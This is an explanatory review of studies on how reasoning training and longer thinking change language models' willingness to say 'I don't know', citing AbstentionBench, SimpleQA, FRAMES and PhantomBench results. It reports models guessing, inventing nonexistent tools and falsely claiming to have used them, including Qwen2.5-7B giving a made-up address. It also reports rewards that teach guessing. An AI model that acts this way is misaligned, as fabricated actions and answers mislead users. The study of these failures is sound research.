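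A difference in the set-up is harder to dismiss. When a reasoning model finished its trace or used up its 4,000 tokens, the software inserted "Final Answer" and the model continued from there. The parent models started their replies without this cue. A number or a name follows "Final Answer" more naturally than a request for the dog's weight does. The broad definition of abstention could add to the effect. Because a caveat counts as abstaining, a reasoning model that learned to answer tersely would lose recall even if it noticed just as many faulty questions. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect the form of the answer, but the published results don't show how many.

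The researchers also varied how long the reasoning models could think. They cut off s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. On the mathematics and science sets, accuracy rose with the budget. Recall stayed flat on one set of school word problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar pattern on the harder sets, but on the school problems it often stopped before 512 tokens, so a larger budget made little difference. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash's bail figure, a very short budget may produce abstentions because the model has no answer yet. Losing these abstentions could explain some of the decline in recall with longer budgets.

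Results for o1 were mixed. On the science questions, it abstained on 63% of the unanswerable items at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Some of that variation may be due to chance, because the original science test has only 198 questions and the researchers used just those with context to delete. On two mathematics sets, the effort setting changed recall by no more than 3 points. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the setting changes, so o1 is a poor model for studying the effect of a longer reasoning trace.

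### Does imitation or reinforcement learning cause the loss?

Both of the AbstentionBench models that lost so much recall had learned to reason only by imitation. The study's only before-and-after evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, which showed a drop of just 1 or 2 points. Tülu 3's last training stage rewarded correct math answers and following instructions that a program could check. This stage is a weak substitute for the training that produced R1, since Tülu 3 remained a chat model without a separate reasoning trace. The drop is also small enough that errors by the judge, which agrees with people only 88% of the time, could account for it.

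The 8B Tülu model's recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply at an earlier stage of training, when its developers first trained it to imitate ordinary assistant replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions. If so, a model can stop pointing out missing information simply because it was trained to imitate answers to answerable questions, even without long reasoning.

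AbstentionBench mostly tests questions that nobody could answer as written. For obscure facts, the closest comparison comes from Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*. They tested chat models, models that had imitated R1's reasoning, and models that had gone on to reinforcement learning on code or mathematics. The questions came from SimpleQA and the smaller FreshQA, a set about both stable and changing facts. These are the numbers of questions that each model did not attempt, out of more than 4,300:

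| Family | Chat model | After imitating reasoning | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

The 32B imitation model attempted about 2,400 more questions than the chat model, but its accuracy was only 2 points higher on SimpleQA, or about 85 questions, and about 1 point higher on FreshQA. Nearly all of the extra attempts therefore produced wrong answers. The prompt asked for a confidence estimate with every answer, so the models could have replaced "I don't know" with guesses they marked as doubtful. They did not do this well. On SimpleQA, the average gap between the 32B model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 62 to 70 points.

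DeepSeek started its 14B and 32B distilled models from raw Qwen 2.5 models, which had never gone through Alibaba's chat training, and not from the Qwen chat models used in this comparison. The reasoning models may have declined less because they never learned to decline, so the comparison doesn't establish that imitation caused nearly all of the difference. The later reinforcement learning did start from the distilled models, so that step is a true before-and-after comparison. But by then the models already attempted about 98% of the questions, so their abstention rate had little room to fall.

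The DeepSeek row also covers wrong and declined answers, whereas the company's own report gave only the share of right answers. On SimpleQA, R1 declined far less often than V3, attempting about 400 more questions. It got roughly 360 more right, so it gave nearly the same number of wrong answers.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination depends on the whole training process. They grouped 12 pairs of models by training method and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of 17,944 trivia questions. They treated lower accuracy as more hallucination.

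| Reasoning training | Comparison | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
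| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
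| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Accuracy rose on both tests in all four pairs that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In each of the other eight pairs, at least one score fell, and so did the average of the two. However, accuracy alone is weak evidence about abstention. Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA's grading instructions, which separate wrong answers from unattempted ones, but they reported only correct answers.

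The group that improved also has the weakest comparisons. Only its larger GLM pair consists of a reasoning model and the base model it was trained from. Qwen3-32B is a single model tested with thinking off and on, R1 and V3 were trained from the same base, and the developers of GLM-4-Z1-9B did not release its base, so the researchers used a chat model instead. The larger GLM model gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, which is about the size of the sampling error, and 2.7 points on TriviaQA, which is well beyond it.

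Some of the losses may come from the model failing to answer rather than stating something false. The researchers describe DeepMath-Zero repeating one invented line of dialogue until it reached its length limit, without giving a final answer. They found such loops in 18% of the model's SimpleQA responses that they classed as hallucinations, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration by asking each question ten times and comparing how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The mismatch shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in the larger GLM pair and grew in the three pairs they tested from the other groups, with the largest increase in Qwen3-14B, from 0.110 to 0.183. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. Nine of the probe's ten reported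 accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so the probe adds no clear independent evidence.

The recipe could explain the AbstentionBench result, since R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 both belong with the imitation-only models. But a recipe that improves accuracy need not preserve abstention. R1 had the full recipe and gave more correct answers than V3, yet in tests by Zeng and colleagues it left only 81 questions unattempted, compared with V3's 480. Results from newer open models don't settle the question in favor of the full recipe either. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that across six pairs of models, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to answering, than their chat counterparts.

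Even the effect on false answers is disputed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three other tests after large-scale reinforcement learning or imitation of long reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites that paper as evidence that reinforcement learning can raise hallucination even after an imitation stage, but treats the effect of the full training process as unsettled.

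### When "I don't know" earns nothing

Researchers who train models themselves can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the problems and rewards a developer chose, which isn't possible when comparing published models. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer.

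After this training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions in each of three test sets. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, a relative drop of nearly three quarters. The largest relative drops were above 80%, according to the paper. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell to 0% on both mathematical sets and to 1% on a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live.

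The researchers then repeated the training with one change: they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. To make them, they had OpenAI's o3-mini edit real problems, for example by deleting a key number or adding an impossible condition. The test results after training were:

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Altered competition problems |
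|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

In each cell, the arrow points from the refusal rate after standard training to the rate after training with the 10% mix. With that mix, three of the four models abstained far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. The small mathematics model showed a comparable change only with a 30% mix. The 1% mix had little effect on any of the models.

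This result shows that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which both versions of the training used, does not have to destroy abstention. What the training rewards makes a large difference. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) supports this, since plain reinforcement learning on underspecified questions made its models both notice missing information and abstain more often.

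The reward also shows what the remedy doesn't teach. Suppose a model thinks a question has probability *u* of being unanswerable, and that any answer it gives has probability *q* of earning the point. Declining has the higher expected reward only if

*u* > *q*.

For a problem that clearly has a solution, *u* is close to zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats "I don't know". The mix rewards a model for recognizing faulty questions, but not for saying "I don't know" when it can't solve a sound one. The question Kalai and colleagues asked about Kalai's birthday is sound because it has a correct answer.

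Shi and colleagues nevertheless take the improvement on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't confirm this, because all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question, however easy, would have scored 100% on the factual set. Some of the training data would also have rewarded a model for declining when it shouldn't, since two of the researchers checked a sample of the edited problems and judged only 87% to be truly unanswerable.

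Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became modestly less accurate at mathematics. It dropped from 90% to 85% on school word problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72% on a broader set of 500. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% cut the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 55% to 45%. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as a refusal. A model that explained what was missing but left a number in the box scored zero, whereas AbstentionBench would probably have accepted the explanation. This strict scoring may be one reason the losses look so much bigger than Tülu's.

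Another controlled run suggests that this kind of reward raises a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on the same collection of mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but also more confident in its wrong answers. Its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. To decline any questions, such a model would need an unusually high confidence threshold for answering.

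### Inventing tools that don't exist

Chatbots increasingly use tools, which are outside programs they call by writing a name and some inputs, for example to look up the weather. When the right tool is missing, the model should say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training makes models more likely to invent a tool instead.

Their test uses 296 tools in two situations. In one, the user asks for a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user wants a weather report. The researchers removed requests that a model could partly answer from general knowledge. Even a chat model can fail this test badly. When a user told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, its response falsely stated that it had used the tool and gave the address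 as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning on tasks that required tools. In one run it had to write out its reasoning before each action, and in the other it called tools directly. The data, reward and training settings were the same in both runs. The rates below are the share of requests on which the model invented or misused a tool, or made up the result.

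| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on tool tasks might teach a model that every request calls for a tool. To check this, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone, with no tools in the data. Fabrication still rose in both situations as the model got better at mathematics, though the researchers showed this only in a graph and did not give final rates in the text. Rewarding a model for solving problems can therefore weaken abstention in a task with very different content.

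The direct-call run is the study's best attempt to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, and the gap of nearly 50 points with no tool is large. But the model that reasoned first also learned far more, raising its score on tool tasks by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for direct calls. That greater improvement, rather than reasoning itself, might have made it more likely to use tools. A fairer check would compare the two runs when their scores were equal.

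A general failure to follow instructions is a less likely explanation. The model that reasoned first lost under 3 points on two tests of instruction following, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when it had no tools, telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced fabrication only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies reduced the rate to 55.8%, but its score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

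Across published models, the increase is often much smaller. With no tool available, DeepSeek-R1 fabricated on 17.6% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 10.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking fabricated on 4.4% and the ordinary Kimi K2 on 1.0%, a difference of about ten requests out of 296. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, but from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, although the reasoning version fabricated more often in every pair the researchers tested, both with no tool and with an irrelevant one.

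The prompts make the figures for irrelevant tools harder to interpret. Reasoning models received an extra instruction to think first and then call functions, and both prompts implied that the model should make a call. The situation with no tool is therefore a cleaner comparison. The grading also used a broad definition of hallucination, which included answering directly, even without a false tool call, and trying to build a suitable tool.

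To find out how mathematics training could affect tool use, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two patterns match. The score stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but dropped below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which the training hadn't covered. This larger change doesn't explain the fabrication, however. After training on tool tasks, the scores for both kinds of prompt fell only to about 0.87 in the early layers, yet that model made things up on 90% of requests or more.

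### How to run a clean comparison

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, describes the 12 pairs of Yao and colleagues as confounded because the data, rewards and optimization all change together. To test the effect of rewards, it proposes starting several copies from one saved model and randomly assigning which rewards each copy is trained with, while keeping everything else fixed, including the training data, token budget and tests. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the outcome varies by chance.

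A test of imitation needs a different control, in which one copy of the model learns from questions with full reasoning chains and another learns from the same questions with only the final answers. If abstention falls equally in both copies, the reasoning chains aren't the cause. The cause could be that every training question had an answer, as Tülu's first stage suggests. A third copy could learn from chains that sometimes end in a justified "I don't know".

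The starting model must abstain often enough for a loss to show. It should also be fairly good at choosing when to abstain, because otherwise a drop might only mean that it had stopped declining at random. The test must pair each unanswerable question with a solvable one to reveal over-abstention. Questions about obscure facts need a separate set, and the experimenter first asks the starting model each of these many times to estimate which ones it can answer correctly. If the model abstains on about 60% of 1,000 unanswerable questions, a change of 5 points is a little over twice the sampling error, not counting variation between training runs.

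Totals can hide what changed, so the experimenter should compare the results for each question before and after training. Suppose a model declined 300 questions before training and still declines 100 of them afterward. If it answers 150 of the other 200 correctly, the training has mostly corrected over-abstention, but if it answers only 10 correctly, the training has mostly taught it to guess. The experimenter should give both models the same prompt and the same cue before the final answer, and count unfinished traces separately. People should check a sample of the grades given to each model's replies, because a judge that grades short chat replies well may misgrade those of a reasoning model.

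Someone who can only download finished models should start by finding the exact parent in the model card, the developer's description of a release, because models that share a family name can have different kinds of parent. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained from a chat model, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained from a base model with no chat training, so comparing the 8B model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also measures the effect of Meta's chat training. They should also check what data was added. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models learned from 600,000 reasoning chains and 200,000 other examples, and a change in how they decline to answer could come from either.

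## Switching thinking on, and making it longer

When models abstain less after reasoning training, the cause could be the changed weights or the reasoning trace. Researchers can test the trace's effect separately by switching thinking on and off in the same model.

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison and also varied the length of the thinking. They first tested 12 reasoning models on a random sample of 800 SimpleQA questions and on the 824 questions in FRAMES. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, each require several facts. In a revision they added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, a set based on what ordinary users ask. They gave no model web access and instructed most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

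### Thinking off and on

Zhao and colleagues tested six models with thinking on and off. Thinking could not be turned off in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, so the researchers ran them at "minimal" effort, at which the average trace was zero tokens long. With thinking on, they ran the two GPT-5 models at low effort and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 2,048 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 a budget of 4,096.

The researchers report right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, and the rest are abstentions. In the table below, the first number in each cell is without thinking and the second is with it. These are the results on SimpleQA:

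| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 97% → 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 51% → 34% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 31% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 27.8 | 37.5 → 46.0 | 39.5 → 26.2 | 49% → 64% |
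| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 28.6 | 29.1 → 59.3 | 58.3 → 12.1 | 33% → 83% |

Thinking made three models decline to answer more often and three less often. With 800 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 percentage points between two settings, and all six changes are larger than that.

Qwen3-8B comes closest to what OpenAI suggested in 2024. With thinking on, its wrong answers fell by 47 points, while its right answers fell by only half a point, or about four questions. If thinking hadn't changed which questions it could answer, and it had declined the extra questions at random, it would have got about 12 right. It got 26, so it was fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B gives 22 right answers, and it got 27, a difference that could be chance.

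Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. With thinking on, its abstention rate fell by 46 percentage points, while its share of right answers rose by 16 points and its share of wrong answers rose by 30. Switching thinking on would benefit only a user willing to accept additional answers with a 35% chance of being right.

GPT-5 also declined fewer questions with thinking on, but it gave fewer wrong answers too, because it got twice as many right. Its answers improved on every other measure in the table, though its abstention rate alone would suggest that thinking had made it less careful.

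FRAMES gives thinking more to do, since the model has to find one fact before it can look for the next:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 79% → 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 | 70% → 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 54.4 → 47.6 | 40% → 42% |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 75.0 → 19.7 | 12% → 44% |
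| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4 → 54.6 | 42.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 85% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 51.0 | 25.1 → 34.7 | 58.0 → 14.3 | 30% → 71% |

All six models got more right with thinking on. GPT-5 improved most, from 15% to 65%. It declined 55 points fewer questions, for a net gain of 50 points in right answers and 5 in wrong ones. Its guessing rate still rose from 12% to 44%. That rate covers only the questions GPT-5 didn't get right. Those made up 85% of the total without thinking, and it could answer most of them after some thought. With thinking on, only the hardest 35% remained. A user would do better with thinking on unless each wrong answer did more than ten times as much harm as a right one did good.

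The effect also depends on the questions. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B declined SimpleQA questions 16 percentage points more often but FRAMES questions 7 points less often. Qwen3-8B declined more questions in both sets, but Yin and colleagues found that switching on thinking made it invent or misuse tools more often when the only tool it had was irrelevant.

One possible reason for the split is that some models can recall more facts than others. With thinking off, a model has to answer or abstain at once, but with thinking on it can first try to recall the fact. The Qwen3 models can recall almost none of the SimpleQA answers, so trying usually doesn't help, while GPT-5 and Gemini can recall many more. Six models are too few to establish this explanation, and GPT-5 mini fits it poorly because it both got more right and abstained more.

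### One sentence in the prompt

The prompts complicate these results. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had declined more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only when sure, and Zhao and colleagues dropped that instruction for these two models. They asked GPT-5 mini simply to give the answer. They told Claude how many thinking tokens it had and, in capital letters, that it must use all of them.

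With thinking off, Claude got the same plain request as GPT-5 mini. Its two settings therefore differ in wording as well as in thinking, and the instruction to keep going may have encouraged it to settle on an answer. Its 13-point drop in abstention on SimpleQA is the weakest of the six results.

GPT-5 mini received the same prompt in both settings, and the prompt didn't mention declining to answer. The rise in its abstention rate from 2.6% to 37.3% is therefore good evidence that thinking can lead a model to abstain without being asked. This comparison is also the closest match to OpenAI's original one between GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, except that the model stays the same.

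The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker than it first seemed. When the researchers reran some models on SimpleQA with the plain request, Qwen3-8B got over 90% of the questions wrong even with thinking on, compared with 30% when the prompt told it to answer only when sure. So thinking alone didn't make this model decline. But with thinking off, it still got 77% wrong when given that instruction, which suggests that thinking may have helped it follow the instruction. Similarly, one possible explanation for o1-preview's results is that it applied OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty more consistently, without detecting gaps in its memory any better.

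For both GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, adding or removing the instruction changed the results more than switching thinking on did. A model tested with a single prompt may therefore behave very differently in a product that uses another prompt.

### More thinking

A model that already thinks can be given more time. For models with effort levels, Zhao and colleagues compared low with high, and for most of these they also tested medium. Gemini and Claude got larger token budgets, and the open models got extra "Waits". The changes in wrong answers on SimpleQA were:

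| Model | How the thinking grew | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Low to high effort | Over +15 |
| o3-mini | Low to high effort | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 to 2,048 tokens | +11 |
| GPT-5 | Low to high effort | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 to 4,096 tokens | About 0 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Added "Waits" | Over −12 |

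For the four OpenAI models in the table, the traces grew at least eightfold, but the models gave few extra right answers. o4-mini also used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as its thinking budget grew to 1,024 tokens, then stopped improving.

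Faulty questions don't explain the rise in wrong answers. The researchers repeated part of the test on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned set of 1,000 questions, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash again gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer.

The results for GPT-5 mini reverse as it thinks longer. Raising its effort from minimal to low, where its traces averaged about 300 tokens, cut wrong answers from 82% to 41% and raised abstentions from 3% to 37%. At high effort, with traces of about 3,300 tokens, wrong answers rose again to at least 56%. If it still got about 22% right, it abstained on no more than about 22%. High effort would therefore seem to increase abstention when compared with minimal effort but reduce it when compared with low effort.

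GPT-5's wrong answers show a similar reversal, falling from 24.5% at minimal effort to 14.9% at low, then rising 9 points at high, to about where they started. But at high effort GPT-5 still got about twice as many questions right as it did without thinking.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows no such reversal. It declined 58% of the SimpleQA questions with thinking off, 30% with a budget of 256 tokens and 12% with 2,048. Some of its abstentions at 256 tokens came from interrupted searches, as with the bail figure. But it declined most often with thinking off, when there is no search to interrupt, so those abstentions must have another cause. The instruction to answer only when sure is an obvious candidate.

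In AbstentionBench, too, a longer budget left s1.1's abstention recall on mathematics questions flat or lower.

### Where the extra wrong answers come from

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same questions at two levels of thinking. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the errors that appeared only at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. On the other two tests, over 85% were. In the models that improved, most of the avoided errors became abstentions rather than right answers (93.1% for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B). The researchers conclude that longer thinking mainly changes whether a model answers or abstains.

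That conclusion fits the flat accuracy, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they look. A response that isn't wrong is either right or an abstention, and a model that knows few of the answers has few right responses. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 3.3% of the SimpleQA questions right and declined 66.7%, so abstentions made up 95% of the responses that weren't wrong. If a model like this made new errors on random questions, about 95% of them would replace abstentions. The 93% for Grok-3 mini needs the same comparison.

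Some responses would also change if the experimenter asked again at the same effort setting, because most models choose their words partly at random. Running each setting twice would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy stops rising. For an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, the trace can only rework information that the weights already contain, so a longer trace can't add any information about the answer. Suppose the weights hold enough to answer a share *K* of the questions, and the model attempts a share *A*. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

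wrong-answer share ≥ *A* − *K*.

Once a model has retrieved what it can, further attempts only add errors. This is compatible with the large gains GPT-5 made when thinking was switched on. A model that answers immediately may fail to retrieve facts it has stored, and a few hundred tokens of thinking seem to be enough to retrieve most of them. This limit on retrieval doesn't determine whether *A* should go up, since a model could use the additional tokens to discover that it doesn't know, as Grok-3 mini seems to have done to a small extent.

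Using more computation doesn't by itself make models answer more often. In a separate experiment, the researchers had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. This used up to 15 times as many tokens, but wrong answers fell in every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, most of the avoided errors became abstentions, with the share ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% for Qwen3-8B.

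Voting favors abstention when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. Suppose it answers "I don't know" in 4 of 15 attempts and names a different person in each of the other 11. "I don't know" wins the vote, even though the model guessed most of the time. A model that produces one long trace instead can give any of the 11 names.

When GPT-5's reasoning tokens increased tenfold, its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points, but its F-score stayed near 52%. The F-score rewards some guessing, so anyone who tracks only that score would miss this effect of longer thinking.

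### Current models at high effort

The models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025. Artificial Analysis lists scores for Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort levels on the current version of AA-Omniscience, using the same questions each time. The share of wrong answers below is accuracy minus the net score.

| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |
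| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 did slightly better at maximum effort than at high effort, with 2 points more right answers and about 1 point fewer wrong ones. Its guessing rate didn't change by more than the rounding error of about 6 points either way. So the extra thinking neither made the model more careful about questions it couldn't answer nor led to a rise in wrong answers like the one seen in GPT-5 mini.

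All three settings for Fable 5.2 use a lot of thinking, so its results don't show what it would do with thinking off or at low effort. In the older models, most of the large changes came between no thinking and a little, or between a little and a lot.

### Names that don't exist

Thinking for longer might help a model answer a SimpleQA question, because an answer exists, but it can't help a model find the date of an event that never happened. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about things that don't exist. They invented 62,411 terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked whether each thing exists, what it means, when it arose and where. A model counts as fabricating if it gives information about the thing as though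 it were real.

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on how the question is worded. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b gave fabricated answers about 4% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but about 73% when asked about a place connected with them.

Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models fabricated more than non-reasoning ones, but the two groups aren't matched. The reasoning group consists of gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The study didn't test Qwen2.5-32B, from which DeepSeek made the distilled model, or a non-reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b. The main comparison group contains smaller models from other developers and Qwen3-8B, which itself has a thinking mode. The groups' results also overlap. When asked what an invented term meant, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fabricated an answer 67% of the time, less often than Gemma 3 12B,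 an ordinary chat model from Google, which did so 87% of the time.

The study does have one test with fixed weights, of gpt-oss-20b at low and medium effort. The model fabricated less at medium effort on every type of question, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found when they raised its effort on SimpleQA. But at medium effort it often hit the token limit before it finished thinking, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished answers. The last column below gives the possible range of fabrication across all questions. The lower figure assumes every unfinished response would have been an abstention, and the higher figure assumes they would all have been fabrications.

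| Question about an invented term | Fabricated, low effort | Fabricated, medium effort (finished only) | Finished at medium | Possible range at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4% | 2% | 98% | 2–4% |
| What does it mean? | 55% | 41% | 80% | 33–53% |
| When did it arise? | 55% | 31% | 51% | 16–65% |
| Where? | 73% | 44% | 25% | 11–86% |

In the worst case, the rate at medium effort is lower only for questions about the meaning of a term, and by just 2 points. For the invented events and works, which Jung and Gonen tested separately, none of the four improvements holds in the worst case. The model may well keep thinking on the questions it is least likely to decline, in which case the finished answers aren't a fair sample. At high effort it finished fewer than 5% of the responses to questions about meaning, date or place, and the researchers didn't report scores for that setting.

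Unfinished traces can't explain the rise in wrong answers on SimpleQA, because Zhao and colleagues' grader would count an empty response as not attempted. That would make the model look more cautious at high effort than it is. The two studies also differ in their questions and prompts, and Jung and Gonen didn't tell the models to answer only when sure. The effect of more thinking on gpt-oss-20b when it is asked about an invented name remains unclear.

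Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model had properly abstained. Eleven contained false claims about something related, such as a real airline's involvement in an accident that never took place. Counting abstentions can therefore miss some fabrication.

### Missing evidence

Two tests from 2026 varied a model's thinking on questions where the supplied material was supposed to contain the needed information. Neither found much improvement, though thinking longer might be expected to help a model notice when that information is missing.

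Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, recorded a weak AI agent, GPT-4o-mini, working on software tasks in the command line. They gave other models up to 60,000 characters of the recordings and asked 529 questions about what had happened. About 105 of these tested whether a model recognized the limits of its evidence. The correct answer to these is usually "cannot determine", but in one published example it is that the record contradicts the claim. A program checked the answers, which ruled out errors from a grading model.

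Here are the percentages of right answers at each level of thinking. The highest level is "max" for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5.

| Model and questions | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, limits of evidence | 58.7 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | 79.2 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.5, limits of evidence | 80.8 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
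| GPT-5.5, all questions | 86.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.6 | 95.3 |

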